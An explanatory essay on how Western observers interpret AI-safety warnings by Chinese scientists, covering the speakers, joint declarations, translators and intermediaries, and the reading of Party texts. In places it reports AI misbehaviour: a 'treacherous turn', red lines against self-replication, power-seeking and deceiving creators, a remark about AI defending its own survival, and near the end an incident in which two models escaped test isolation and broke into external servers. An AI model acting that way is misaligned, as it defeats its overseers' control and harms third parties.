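# How Western observers interpret AI safety statements by Chinese scientists

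## The scientists, their statements and the three ways of reading them

Since about 2020 a small group of senior Chinese scientists has warned in public that advanced AI could escape human control, and some of them have spoken of human extinction. Western readers care about these warnings for political as much as scientific reasons. China is the main rival of the United States in AI, and if its leading experts fear the technology, the two countries may have something to negotiate about. For several years outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists shared the fear. In August 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reported mounting evidence that they did. Readers still dispute whether the warnings are honest expert judgement, signals that the Chinese state has approved, or moves in a contest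 with the US.

### The speakers

Six scientists come up most often in English-language discussion. Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) has the greatest scientific standing. Born in China, he spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua University in Beijing, and graduates of his selective "Yao Class" there have founded AI companies. He is now dean of both Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

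Gao Wen has unusual political access. When Sheehan wrote, Gao directed a major AI laboratory, held a deanship at Peking University and sat on several government advisory bodies. He was also the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group. Zheng Nanning has since briefed the Politburo too, in April 2025, and then warned of loss of control over AI at that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, as the Chinese safety firm Concordia AI reported in its newsletter *Special Edition*.

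Xue Lan is a scholar of technology policy, not a computer scientist. He has chaired the AI governance committee of China's science ministry and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls him and Yao "policy entrepreneurs", people who carry ideas into government without being officials. Ya-Qin Zhang (Zhang Yaqin) was president of the search company Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zhou Bowen is director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated laboratory that publishes a great deal of safety research.

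Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is probably the bluntest of the six. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and other remarks.

These posts matter because, as Sheehan notes, academics fill China's advisory bodies and officials consult them as they draft policy, whereas technology executives dominate the American debate. An analyst can therefore learn something about policy from a lecture by a Tsinghua dean, which is seldom true of a lecture by an American dean. The deans do not all agree, however. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao described AI with general human-level ability as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

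### The statements

English readers use the phrase "statements by Chinese scientists" for several different things. Some are talks and papers in Chinese, addressed to other Chinese experts. Others are international open letters, joint texts that Chinese and Western scientists negotiated, or official documents that scientists helped to draft.

Among Chinese-language texts, Western analysts have given the most attention to *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They traced the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across most tasks, to three sources: uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable autonomous consciousness. They proposed assessing an AGI by its ability, motivation and behaviour. From Western writing they took the idea of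 a "treacherous turn", in which a system that obeyed people while it was weak may stop once it surpasses them. They also complained that Chinese universities and companies focused more on developing AI than on making AGI safe.

One sentence of the paper is quoted far more widely than the rest, and it is conditional: if AI reaches an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of self-improvement, then "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The authors meant that this default could be avoided, and they went on to recommend a controlled version of the same process. Gao is listed last of the paper's seven authors. Sheehan introduces it as work that Gao coauthored and treats it as important because of Gao's rank. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, credit the same sentence to scientists from Peking University's computer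 science department, which makes it sound much less like a statement from a senior figure. An advisory project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper, so it also had an official sponsor.

Open letters are shorter and contain less of the signers' own reasoning. Zeng signed the March 2023 letter that asked for a pause in giant AI experiments. The best known of these texts, released on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence on extinction. It says that the world should give reducing this risk the same "global priority" as preventing nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) lists three Chinese experts (Zhang, Zeng and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua) among the more than 370 signatories at release. Yao had not signed by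 then, but he and Zhang both signed the October 2025 call to halt work on AI that surpasses human intelligence, which had more than 800 signatories when first released, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025).

Joint papers commit their authors to more detail. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) had 25 authors, four of them at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist not to be confused with Gao Wen. It warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that the outcome could include "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The paper is best known for calling on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on "AI safety and ethical use" and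 a list of research problems, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to the reduction of bias. People often shorten this to a third of company budgets for safety research, which is a little narrower than the original. The paper also called for governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. Taken at face value, these demands apply to Chinese developers as much as to American ones.

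Yao and Zhang then helped to found a standing forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior scientists meet unofficially. They convened its first meeting near Oxford in October 2023 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The participants asked for mandatory registration of models above a certain capability, and for "red lines" that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. They repeated the one-third figure as a minimum for leading developers and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text in both languages, and the two versions differ at the most quoted point. In English the signatories believe that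 AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese has *jiang* (将), "will", instead of "may". The difference may only reflect a translator's choice, but the Chinese version is the stronger one here, contrary to the suspicion that Chinese scientists save their strong words for foreigners.

Four more dialogues followed, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The Beijing meeting defined red lines, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises as ruling out AI systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The emphasis had shifted by the London meeting, where the signatories warned mainly that groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and placed loss of control among the challenges still ahead.

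Official documents are the hardest statements to attribute to particular people. In 2021 the expert committee that Xue chaired issued ethical norms with a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Two years later Xi Jinping, China's leader, put almost the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative. In September 2025 experts and policy advisers under a state standards body produced the second version of an AI Safety Governance Framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see in the framework a growing concern with loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Scientists' ideas clearly reach such texts, but an outsider cannot tell which sentences the scientists wanted and which the officials wanted. The Chinese word *anquan* makes this harder because it means both "safety" and "security".

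### The observers

The people who interpret this material for English readers have different aims. Think-tank analysts such as Sheehan follow Chinese documents over years, mostly to work out what the government will do next. The newsletter *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly treats leading scientists' commentary as clues to where Chinese policy and technology are heading.

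Safety organisations tend to look for evidence that agreement is possible. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Its July 2026 memo cites remarks by a vice premier, an ambassador and Xi, alongside remarks by Zeng, Yao and Xue, as proof of a desire to coordinate. Several of Zeng's remarks do not fit that description. For example, his comment that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants is about danger and does not show what agreement Beijing would sign.

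Writers on national security and Chinese propaganda read the same material with more suspicion. The China Media Project, which studies how the Party uses the media, argues that America's retreat from AI regulation does not make Chinese leaders' rhetoric any more sincere. It would judge their promises against safety failures that remain unresolved.

Journalists and forum authors often meet the statements second-hand, as a few striking quotations, which can give a misleading picture of Chinese opinion. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* set the results of a survey of elite Chinese students beside China's military uses of AI and its wish to shape international norms. The same results surprised a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The students were more hopeful than worried about AI and ranked it low as an existential risk, but articles and social media had left the commenter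 thinking that Chinese academics were more worried than American ones. The commenter wondered about having relied too much on anecdote, which seems right. Wasil and Durgin, for instance, say openly that they looked only for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, and they describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority.

### Three readings

On the *sincere reading*, a statement reports what the scientist believes about AI risk. On the *state-signal reading*, the scientist speaks with official approval, so the statement is evidence of the state's intentions. On the *strategic reading*, the scientist speaks to gain influence or advantage for China, whatever he or she believes.

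A single statement can reflect belief, permission and purpose at once, though analysts often argue as if only one of these could be true. Yao once told the Chinese business outlet Yicai, at a World AI Conference, that AGI makes safety more critical because it lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A theorist of computation would make that point anywhere, but Yao made it at a conference that the Chinese authorities use to present their AI policy to the world. Yicai Global's report, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, then turns to Shanghai's favourable conditions for advancing AI safety governance. Beijing has proposed the city as the seat of a world AI organisation. The remark can be Yao's honest opinion, acceptable to the authorities and good for Shanghai.

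The dispute is over which motive explains a statement, meaning the motive without which the scientist would have kept quiet or said something else. The three readings predict different things. If belief explains the warnings, they should continue when they become inconvenient to the state, though perhaps in private. If approval explains them, official policy should move in the same direction as the warnings, and many speakers should change their positions at about the same time. If advantage explains them, calls for restraint should fade once restraint would hurt China more than its rivals.

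A second mistake is to confuse the scientists with the state. Sheehan was referring to the government's decision to attend Britain's AI summit in 2023 when he asked whether China's conduct showed "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". When AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether there is a national commitment or "mostly talk", it is discussing CnAISDA, the safety association that China launched in 2025. Even Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI, in July 2026, left contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* unsure whether China's leaders worry about the problem as safety researchers understand it. None of these doubts concerns the sincerity of Yao or Zeng. A reader could believe everything Zeng says and still expect the Chinese government to do nothing.

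Chinese observers have the same trouble interpreting American statements. Dong, writing from Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that when the words for a real risk also serve to shut out a competitor, the two purposes become hard to tell apart. To observers in Beijing, safety tests built around American companies' closed models look inseparable from those companies' interests.

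### "China won't slow down"

Much of the Western interest in these readings comes from one argument about American policy, which Thompson (2026) describes in *How China Thinks About AI*. The argument is that America must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. Thompson, an American journalist, had heard this from many people in and around the AI industry who first admitted that they were not experts on China, and he asked a dozen China experts about it.

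Politicians use a shorter version. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", quoted in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

The scientists' statements bear on the third step, that China will not slow down, but their implications depend on the reading. If the warnings are approved signals, that step is doubtful, and an American government has reason to test it by making an offer. If they are strategic, the step stands, and talk of a joint slowdown may be a way to hold America back. Many safety advocates find the sincere reading the most encouraging. On that reading, some well-placed people in China would probably argue for a slowdown, but it is unclear whether they would persuade the government.

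The second step is a separate matter, because someone who thinks America should slow down alone, or that its lead is large enough to allow a slowdown, does not need to know what Yao believes. Johnson did not entirely rule out the third step. He rejected a transnational regulator, but he expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI when they met later that month, and said he was sure the two would need to "make commitments to one another".

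## How Chinese statements reach English readers

Many people who argue about whether China would slow down cannot read the Chinese texts, so they depend on others to find and translate them. Careful journalists depend on others too. For example, the experts Thompson interviewed also sent him the primary sources he read. A few newsletters, university projects and think tanks do most of the finding and translating, and their choices largely determine which Chinese scientists English readers have heard of.

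On 13 September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post about living alongside machines with superhuman abilities, and it went viral. Five days later, Irene Zhang (2026) translated several passages into English, with commentary, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run efficiently on its chips, and he expected AI to match him at it within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the models anyway. He also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. An editor can use the post to illustrate Chinese resentment of American companies, by quoting the remark about Anthropic, or as evidence that Chinese engineers feel trapped in a race.

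Some of the filtering happened before translation. Liu described two possible futures, communism and the dystopia of the video game Cyberpunk 2077, but cut his description of communism short because he feared the rest would not pass the censors.

Official Chinese texts often reach English readers along with someone's judgement of them. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival. Within days *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) described the essay on LessWrong and included Matt Sheehan's judgement that this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post added two qualifications, which are lost if only Sheehan's judgement is repeated: the essay did not call for a slowdown, and some Chinese readers take its term for "intelligence explosion"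 more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

### The translators

Some projects translate whole documents. DigiChina, based at Stanford University and funded mostly by the Ford Foundation, has translated Chinese technology policy, including data rules and AI, since 2017. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also translates many government documents. *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists CSET's 2026 translations of a draft policy on training data and a plan for AI in education. Both projects are good places to check the wording of a policy, but they are less likely to include a lecture by a computer scientist who is worried about AI.

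ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits the creation of CSET to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds a great deal of AI safety research. The documents CSET has translated include an education plan and a data policy, which show little sign that this funding tilts its selection towards catastrophic risk.

*Interpret: China*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, translates small groups of texts and asks specialists to comment. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers discussed four texts from when ChatGPT was new: an academic article on national security, a white paper on AI-generated content, remarks by a vice minister of science and the record of a cabinet meeting on rural development. The risks they identified from these texts were politically undesirable content, leaked data, unemployment and American dominance.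 Neither commentator mentioned loss of control. Someone who learned about Chinese thinking on AI from these four texts would be unlikely to guess that Zeng was talking at the UN about extinction.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, chooses what to translate more freely. He started his newsletter, *ChinAI*, in 2018, and told McKinsey that he usually translates in full a Chinese article, white paper or blog post that he enjoyed reading that week. Payment is optional, and all readers get the same content. Ding published twelve issues between early March and the start of June 2026, on subjects such as campus surveillance and DeepSeek's latest model. Only one issue's title mentions safety. Because Ding does not specifically look for safety material, this gives a very rough idea of how much Chinese writing on AI is about safety, although he chooses pieces by personal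 taste and they are not a random sample.

Sinification translates essays by Chinese scholars and gives readers more help than most. Its translation of Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations, in *China's AI Strategy* has an introduction by an outside specialist, a list of key points and a profile of Di that mentions his contacts with several ministries. It also prints important Chinese phrases in brackets. In the English text, Di calls the dream of superintelligence "copium", internet slang for a comforting delusion, but the bracketed Chinese is the ordinary word for a placebo. Readers who saw only the English would think Di more flippant than he is.

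Concordia AI, based in Beijing, usually summarises texts instead of translating them in full. It describes itself as a social enterprise that advises on AI safety, supports safety researchers in China and promotes international cooperation. Its *AI Safety in China #1* (2023) announced a newsletter on China's part in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models". A typical item gives the background, summarises the speech or paper and ends with a paragraph on its implications, so readers get an interpretation along with the news.

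Concordia also publishes long surveys of the field. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, and named 11 research groups that wrote many of them. The monthly count had reached 57 by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is fast growth if Concordia counted the same way throughout. Calculating the share of Chinese AI research that goes to safety would also require a figure for all Chinese AI papers.

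The Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative focuses more on analysis than translation. Its staff follow institutions and drafts over time, as in Carnegie's study of CnAISDA, and talk to people in China. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had asked people involved in the 2025 safety framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They answered that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. A translation of the framework could not have provided this answer, but outsiders cannot check it. ChinaTalk, which Jordan Schneider founded and edits, publishes both interviews like this one and translated excerpts. Sinocism, Bill Bishop's subscription newsletter, covers Chinese politics as a whole, with AI as one subject among many.

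Most of these projects are still active. Concordia published a newsletter on 29 October 2026, ChinaTalk was publishing translations in September, and Sheehan was commenting in November. DigiChina publishes irregularly, but it gathered expert comment on Xi's July speech. Ding published his 365th issue in the summer. It is less clear whether Sinification, Sinocism and *Interpret: China* are still adding material on AI.

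### A study made of quotations

In 2024, Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by experts and officials in the United States and China, aiming to replace partisan talk about the two countries. They first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, which led them to other search terms, including "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials, senior academics and others likely to advise the government. They used English translations where these existed, and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the other passages.

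A comparison of Chinese and American texts concluded that experts in both countries worry about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. But the Chinese texts dealt with content that offends "core Socialist values", while the American ones discussed the work of the US AI Safety Institute.

The paper prints twelve Chinese quotations from only seven sources. Four quotations are from the Global AI Governance Initiative. Three are from one set of security requirements by TC260, a national standards committee. Only one of those three concerns models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and the other two are about forbidden content. Another quotation is the "intelligence explosion" sentence by Liu Yuqing and colleagues, whose paper was already available in English on the journal's website.

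The remaining four are by individual scientists: Zeng Yi, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua and Fang Binxing, a specialist in network security. Fang wrote in 2020 that AI systems might one day harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin cite a website called Chinese Perspectives on AI, which Concordia built, as the source for all four. Someone who read Concordia's newsletter and then this study might think that two independent searches had found the same worried scientists, but for named individuals the study relied on Concordia's search.

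Another weakness of the comparison is that most of the American quotations come from lawmakers or congressional testimony, while the Chinese ones come from professors, regulators and a diplomatic initiative. People write differently for a Senate committee than for a Chinese magazine, so similar wording may not mean the same thing in both.

A collection of this kind cannot show how common a view is. A search for "existential risk" will miss a scientist who finds the idea silly and never uses the phrase, and Wasil and Durgin left out dismissive uses because they wanted statements that acknowledged the danger. The quotations also cannot show a trend, because remarks from 2020 are mixed with remarks from 2024. Wasil and Durgin admit that their method was subjective and did not cover private discussions. Their collection was still useful in 2024 because it established that several prominent people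 in China had publicly described these dangers.

### What selection does to the picture

Selection also happens within a single speech. In May 2023 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, spoke mostly about the benefits of large AI models, but also called for humanity to avoid losing control of advanced AI. Concordia's headline was about the warning, though the item below it fairly explained that the speech was largely positive. It also quoted Li's argument that a country must get to "the cards table" before it can influence the rules. Someone who skims headlines will remember a Chinese chief executive who fears AI. In the same issue, Concordia reported both Zeng's warning to the UN about extinction and his doubt that generative AI was really intelligent, but the warning is much easier to quote alone.

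What Xue Lan seems to believe depends on which text the reader has seen. He co-signed the 2023 paper that warned of an irreversible loss of control. In an interview that the newsletter Pekingnology published in English, he said that Europeans and Americans fear technology getting out of control, partly because of their memory of earlier industrial revolutions. The two statements are compatible, since he was describing public attitudes in the interview, but someone compiling his views could cite the paper to present him as worried or the interview to present him as unworried.

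The bias can also run the other way. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Researchers who study Party control of the media are as likely to find politics in a safety document as Concordia is to find safety, and both can be right about the passages they quote.

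A few Western commentators also appear repeatedly. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin think tank, commented on the *Interpret: China* texts and wrote Sinification's introduction to Di. Sheehan's views reach readers through Carnegie, ChinaTalk, Thompson's article and LessWrong. Agreement among several articles may therefore reflect only one person's opinion.

Some of the apparent agreement between Chinese and Western scientists arises because Western warnings circulate widely in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that threads about "AI 2027", an American forecast of very rapid progress, drew nearly 200,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Western warnings can also return to English readers through the Chinese press. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated into English a Chinese press report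 about an American news story on three worried Anthropic researchers. A Chinese scientist who has read the Western arguments may be entirely convinced by them, but his agreement is weaker evidence than if he had reached the same conclusion independently.

Some intermediaries take part in the events they report. Concordia AI, which exists partly to promote cooperation, co-hosted a forum in Beijing in June 2023 and described it in its own newsletter. At the forum, Yao and Stuart Russell discussed how to cooperate before an arms race began. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) came out late because the staff had been taking part in the Paris AI summit, which they then covered. In October 2026, a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco on China's approach to safety. Maxwell (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, wrote in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area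 to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that talks on the trip also covered coordinated efforts to slow AI development. The American researchers were particularly interested in asking Concordia whether China would slow down if the US did.

Concordia is not alone in this. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, was previously responsible for Yale's unofficial dialogues between the two countries (ChinaFile, *Graham Webster*). Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia and Scott Singer, co-director of Carnegie's initiative, both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People who have spent years building such contacts have some reason to believe the contacts are worthwhile.

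The intermediaries can answer part of this criticism well. They are open about their focus, and they know the speakers because they attend the meetings. Concordia states that it has no government affiliation and takes no money from governments or political groups, though it does not name its funders in that statement. It also publishes evidence that China is less concerned about AI risk, which an organisation that wanted only to reassure foreigners would leave out. For example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

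They can also argue that Western readers knew little about Chinese safety work at first, so someone had to go looking for it. The introduction to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an interview with Ng and Concordia's head, Brian Tse, says that this work is much more advanced than people generally appreciate. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that most of the statements in the survey were in Chinese, many of them from talks to exclusively Chinese audiences, and that nobody had promoted them abroad.

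This is a convincing answer to the claim that the intermediaries invented or staged Chinese concern, but it does not show how typical the concern is. A faithfully translated speech may still be unusual, and most of these projects do not indicate how many other speeches the translator passed over.

### Shrinking access

Better sampling would need wide access to Chinese sources, but that access has been getting worse. Victor (2024), a former China analyst at the US Defense Department, interviewed specialists from government, universities, companies and the press for *China's Thickening Information Fog*, an article in the CIA's journal. Victor found that controls had tightened in so many areas at once that the change looked lasting. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to CNKI, the main archive of Chinese academic journals and theses. Some access returned in 2024, but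 not to certain journals related to national security. MERICS calculated that Chinese ministries published 68 percent of their top-level policy documents in 2022, down from 88 percent in 2015.

People in China have also become harder to reach. The *New York Times* had twelve correspondents there in 2008 and two in 2024. In 2021 Beijing barred MERICS, Arcesati's employer, from travel to China and from contact with Chinese organisations. Since 2016 Chinese academics have needed their university's approval for foreign trips and collaborations, and in 2020 universities began to apply the rule to online events, often refusing permission. Candid discussion has moved from open social media to private WeChat groups.

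The losses affect some statements about AI safety more than others. International open letters and IDAIS declarations appear in English anyway, and officials have no reason to hide them. The sources most at risk are those that would help a reader interpret these texts: specialist journals, internal policy papers and frank conversation among colleagues. Victor points out that the Party's tight control of the press can also be informative, because whatever appears there closely reflects the Party's preferences and can reveal a change of policy. This helps analysts see what the state will tolerate, but the same control makes a scientist's private opinion harder to find.

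With fewer intermediaries left, an organisation that can still bring Chinese and Western scientists together will supply a larger share of what outsiders know. It also has more to lose by offending its hosts, which gives it an incentive to soften its work. None of the projects has admitted to doing so for this reason.

Foreigners can still hear Chinese speakers discuss safety at a public conference, but they have more trouble getting private meetings with the companies that would have to carry out any slowdown in AI development. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes first-hand accounts by three analysts who travelled to Shanghai for the World AI Conference that July. In the same month, Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing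 AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) cites observers who saw the refusal as a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy, although the group had arrived just as Washington was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models.

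## Weighing a statement by its speaker, outlet and wording

Analysts who cannot question Chinese officials or companies can still judge published texts by who issued them, where they appeared and which official phrases they use. Specialists learned to do this by studying the Party press during the Cold War, because few foreigners could work in China for much of that period. Analysts of Chinese AI policy now use the same method, though they rarely explain it to their readers.

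Godwin and Miller (2013) set out the rules in unusual detail in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*. They were writing for the US National Defense University about whether China would still give warning before it used military force. Their rules therefore cover statements that the Chinese government wants a foreign opponent to understand. A Party document about AI may have no such purpose, so the rules may not carry over completely.

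### The ladder of authority

The method begins with the rank of whoever is speaking. Godwin and Miller sort statements into three groups, each with its own order:

| Rank | Leaders | Government | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Second | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign Ministry statement | Commentator article |
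| Third | Head of a Central Committee department, or minister | Foreign Ministry spokesman's statement | "Observer" article |
| Lowest | Provincial Party chief or governor | Remark at a Foreign Ministry briefing | Other semi-official commentary |

*People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and its editorials and commentator articles represent the committee's views. Most of what it publishes, including news reports and articles signed by an individual, lacks this authority, even when printed beside an editorial. Editorials in other newspapers, such as the army's, are at least one step further from the leadership. A leader's remarks are safest to use when Chinese media have published them, because officials have then checked the text.

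The analyst then looks at the wording. The Party fixes the phrasing of its important positions, and a change in one of these set phrases (*tifa*) may be a political signal. In military disputes, the phrases range in severity from saying an opponent is "playing with fire" to saying China "will certainly counterattack" if attacked. Godwin and Miller caution that many such phrases also appear in minor commentary, where they mean much less, so they tell analysts to pay attention to the authority of the source rather than the theme.

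Before China attacked Vietnam in 1979, its warnings came from increasingly authoritative sources and became harsher. In July 1978 local border officials were protesting. On 7 November the Foreign Ministry protested in its own name and told Vietnam not to mistake restraint for weakness. A *People's Daily* editorial followed three days later. On 25 December another editorial declared that Vietnam would "meet the punishment it deserves" if its incursions continued. Chinese troops crossed the border on 17 February, nearly eight weeks later.

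A policy document such as a Party decision may cover a whole subject in one short clause, so analysts also look at the surrounding text, and then at the official articles that explain the document in the following weeks.

Two phrases about AI show why observers need context when they compare wording. For years, senior leaders asked for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judged from the context that they mostly meant national security and China's own control over the technology, although the phrase sounds like a concern of safety researchers. The call to keep AI "always under human control" gained weight when Xi adopted it from the norms of Xue Lan's committee, and Sheehan then counted it as a principle that the top leadership endorsed.

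### The Third Plenum clause

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy. The decision it issued has very high authority because the committee adopted it as a body. One clause was about AI. In the Party's official English translation, China would "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan offers a more direct translation: "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

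The official English translation is softer than the direct one. "Oversight systems" could mean little more than monitoring, while "regulation" suggests rules that companies would have to obey. The direct translation also keeps "AI safety" together as the name of a subject, as researchers use it, while the official one turns it into a general wish for AI to be safe. Someone who read only the official version might well miss that the Party had proposed to regulate something called AI safety. Both versions leave unclear what kind of safety the Party had in mind, because *anquan* also means security.

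The clause appears in a long section on national security, under a heading about public security governance, in a passage on disaster prevention and relief that also lists food and drug safety and early warning and control of biological risks. From this placement, Sheehan concluded that the Party was thinking of large threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He was confident that the clause did not refer to politically unwelcome chatbot output, because the decision deals with generated content in a separate section.

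This inference seems sound, but it only narrows the meaning. The item just before AI is a vague call to strengthen cybersecurity. An analyst who gave most weight to that item could read the clause as being about AI-assisted hacking. One who gave more weight to biosafety would think of a technology that can cause mass harm by escaping, which is closer to what Yao and Zeng fear. The decision does not mention loss of control.

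The follow-up articles emphasized different risks. An official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that Western safety researchers discuss. An opinion article in *People's Daily* came much closer to those researchers' concerns, stressing the potential dangers of large models and calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. By Godwin and Miller's rules, the explainer should count for more because it accompanied the decision. An analyst looking for signs of agreement with the West would naturally quote the opinion article, but it does not represent the Central Committee's position merely because *People's Daily* printed it.

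Sheehan also found the wording of the explainers significant. He told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that they tended to group AI safety with large-scale industrial safety, or to use terms previously applied to large industrial accidents. He said this was the first direct reference to AI safety, in the sense of public safety, in such a high-level policy document. This is good evidence that the subject had moved up the Party's agenda. It is weaker evidence of concern about human extinction, because people also regulate chemical plants, which they don't expect to pose that risk.

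### The Qiushi essay

The *Qiushi* essay of 16 November 2026 is worded more strongly than the plenum clause but has much less authority. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (on how to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks to human survival might even appear.

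Sheehan judged this the strongest such language in so authoritative an outlet, but jacquesthibs also reports that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a shift in policy. The two opinions are compatible, because Sheehan was comparing the essay with earlier texts and, in the words quoted, did not claim that it committed the government to anything.

The cautious reading fits Godwin and Miller's rules. They recognise only *People's Daily* as a channel for authoritative press comment on international disputes, and they exclude signed articles even there. Their chronology of the Vietnam crisis includes a commentator article from *Red Flag*, the journal that *Qiushi* replaced in 1988, but Qing's essay is not labelled as a commentator article. Its byline gives no title or affiliation and may be a pen name for a group of writers, a common practice in the Party press.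 If so, the essay would be more than one person's opinion, but it would still rank well below an editorial in *People's Daily*.

Statements by leaders also outrank Qing's essay. MIRI cites Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and one by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos in January 2025, which belong on the top two rungs. In the lines Qing quotes, Xi asks countries to strengthen their awareness of risk and to ensure that AI is safe and controllable, which is milder than Qing's own warning. An analyst who wants to know China's policy should start with Xi's words. The essay is better evidence of what the editors of a Party journal now feel able to print.

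An earlier text from the same publisher makes the change clearer. A week after Xi's speech, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. It discussed a recent accident at OpenAI in which two of the company's models, during a cybersecurity test, got past the barriers meant to isolate them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong attributed the larger fears to foreigners: Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk. The commentary also gave the dissenting view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, before concluding that more and more people regard the risk as real.

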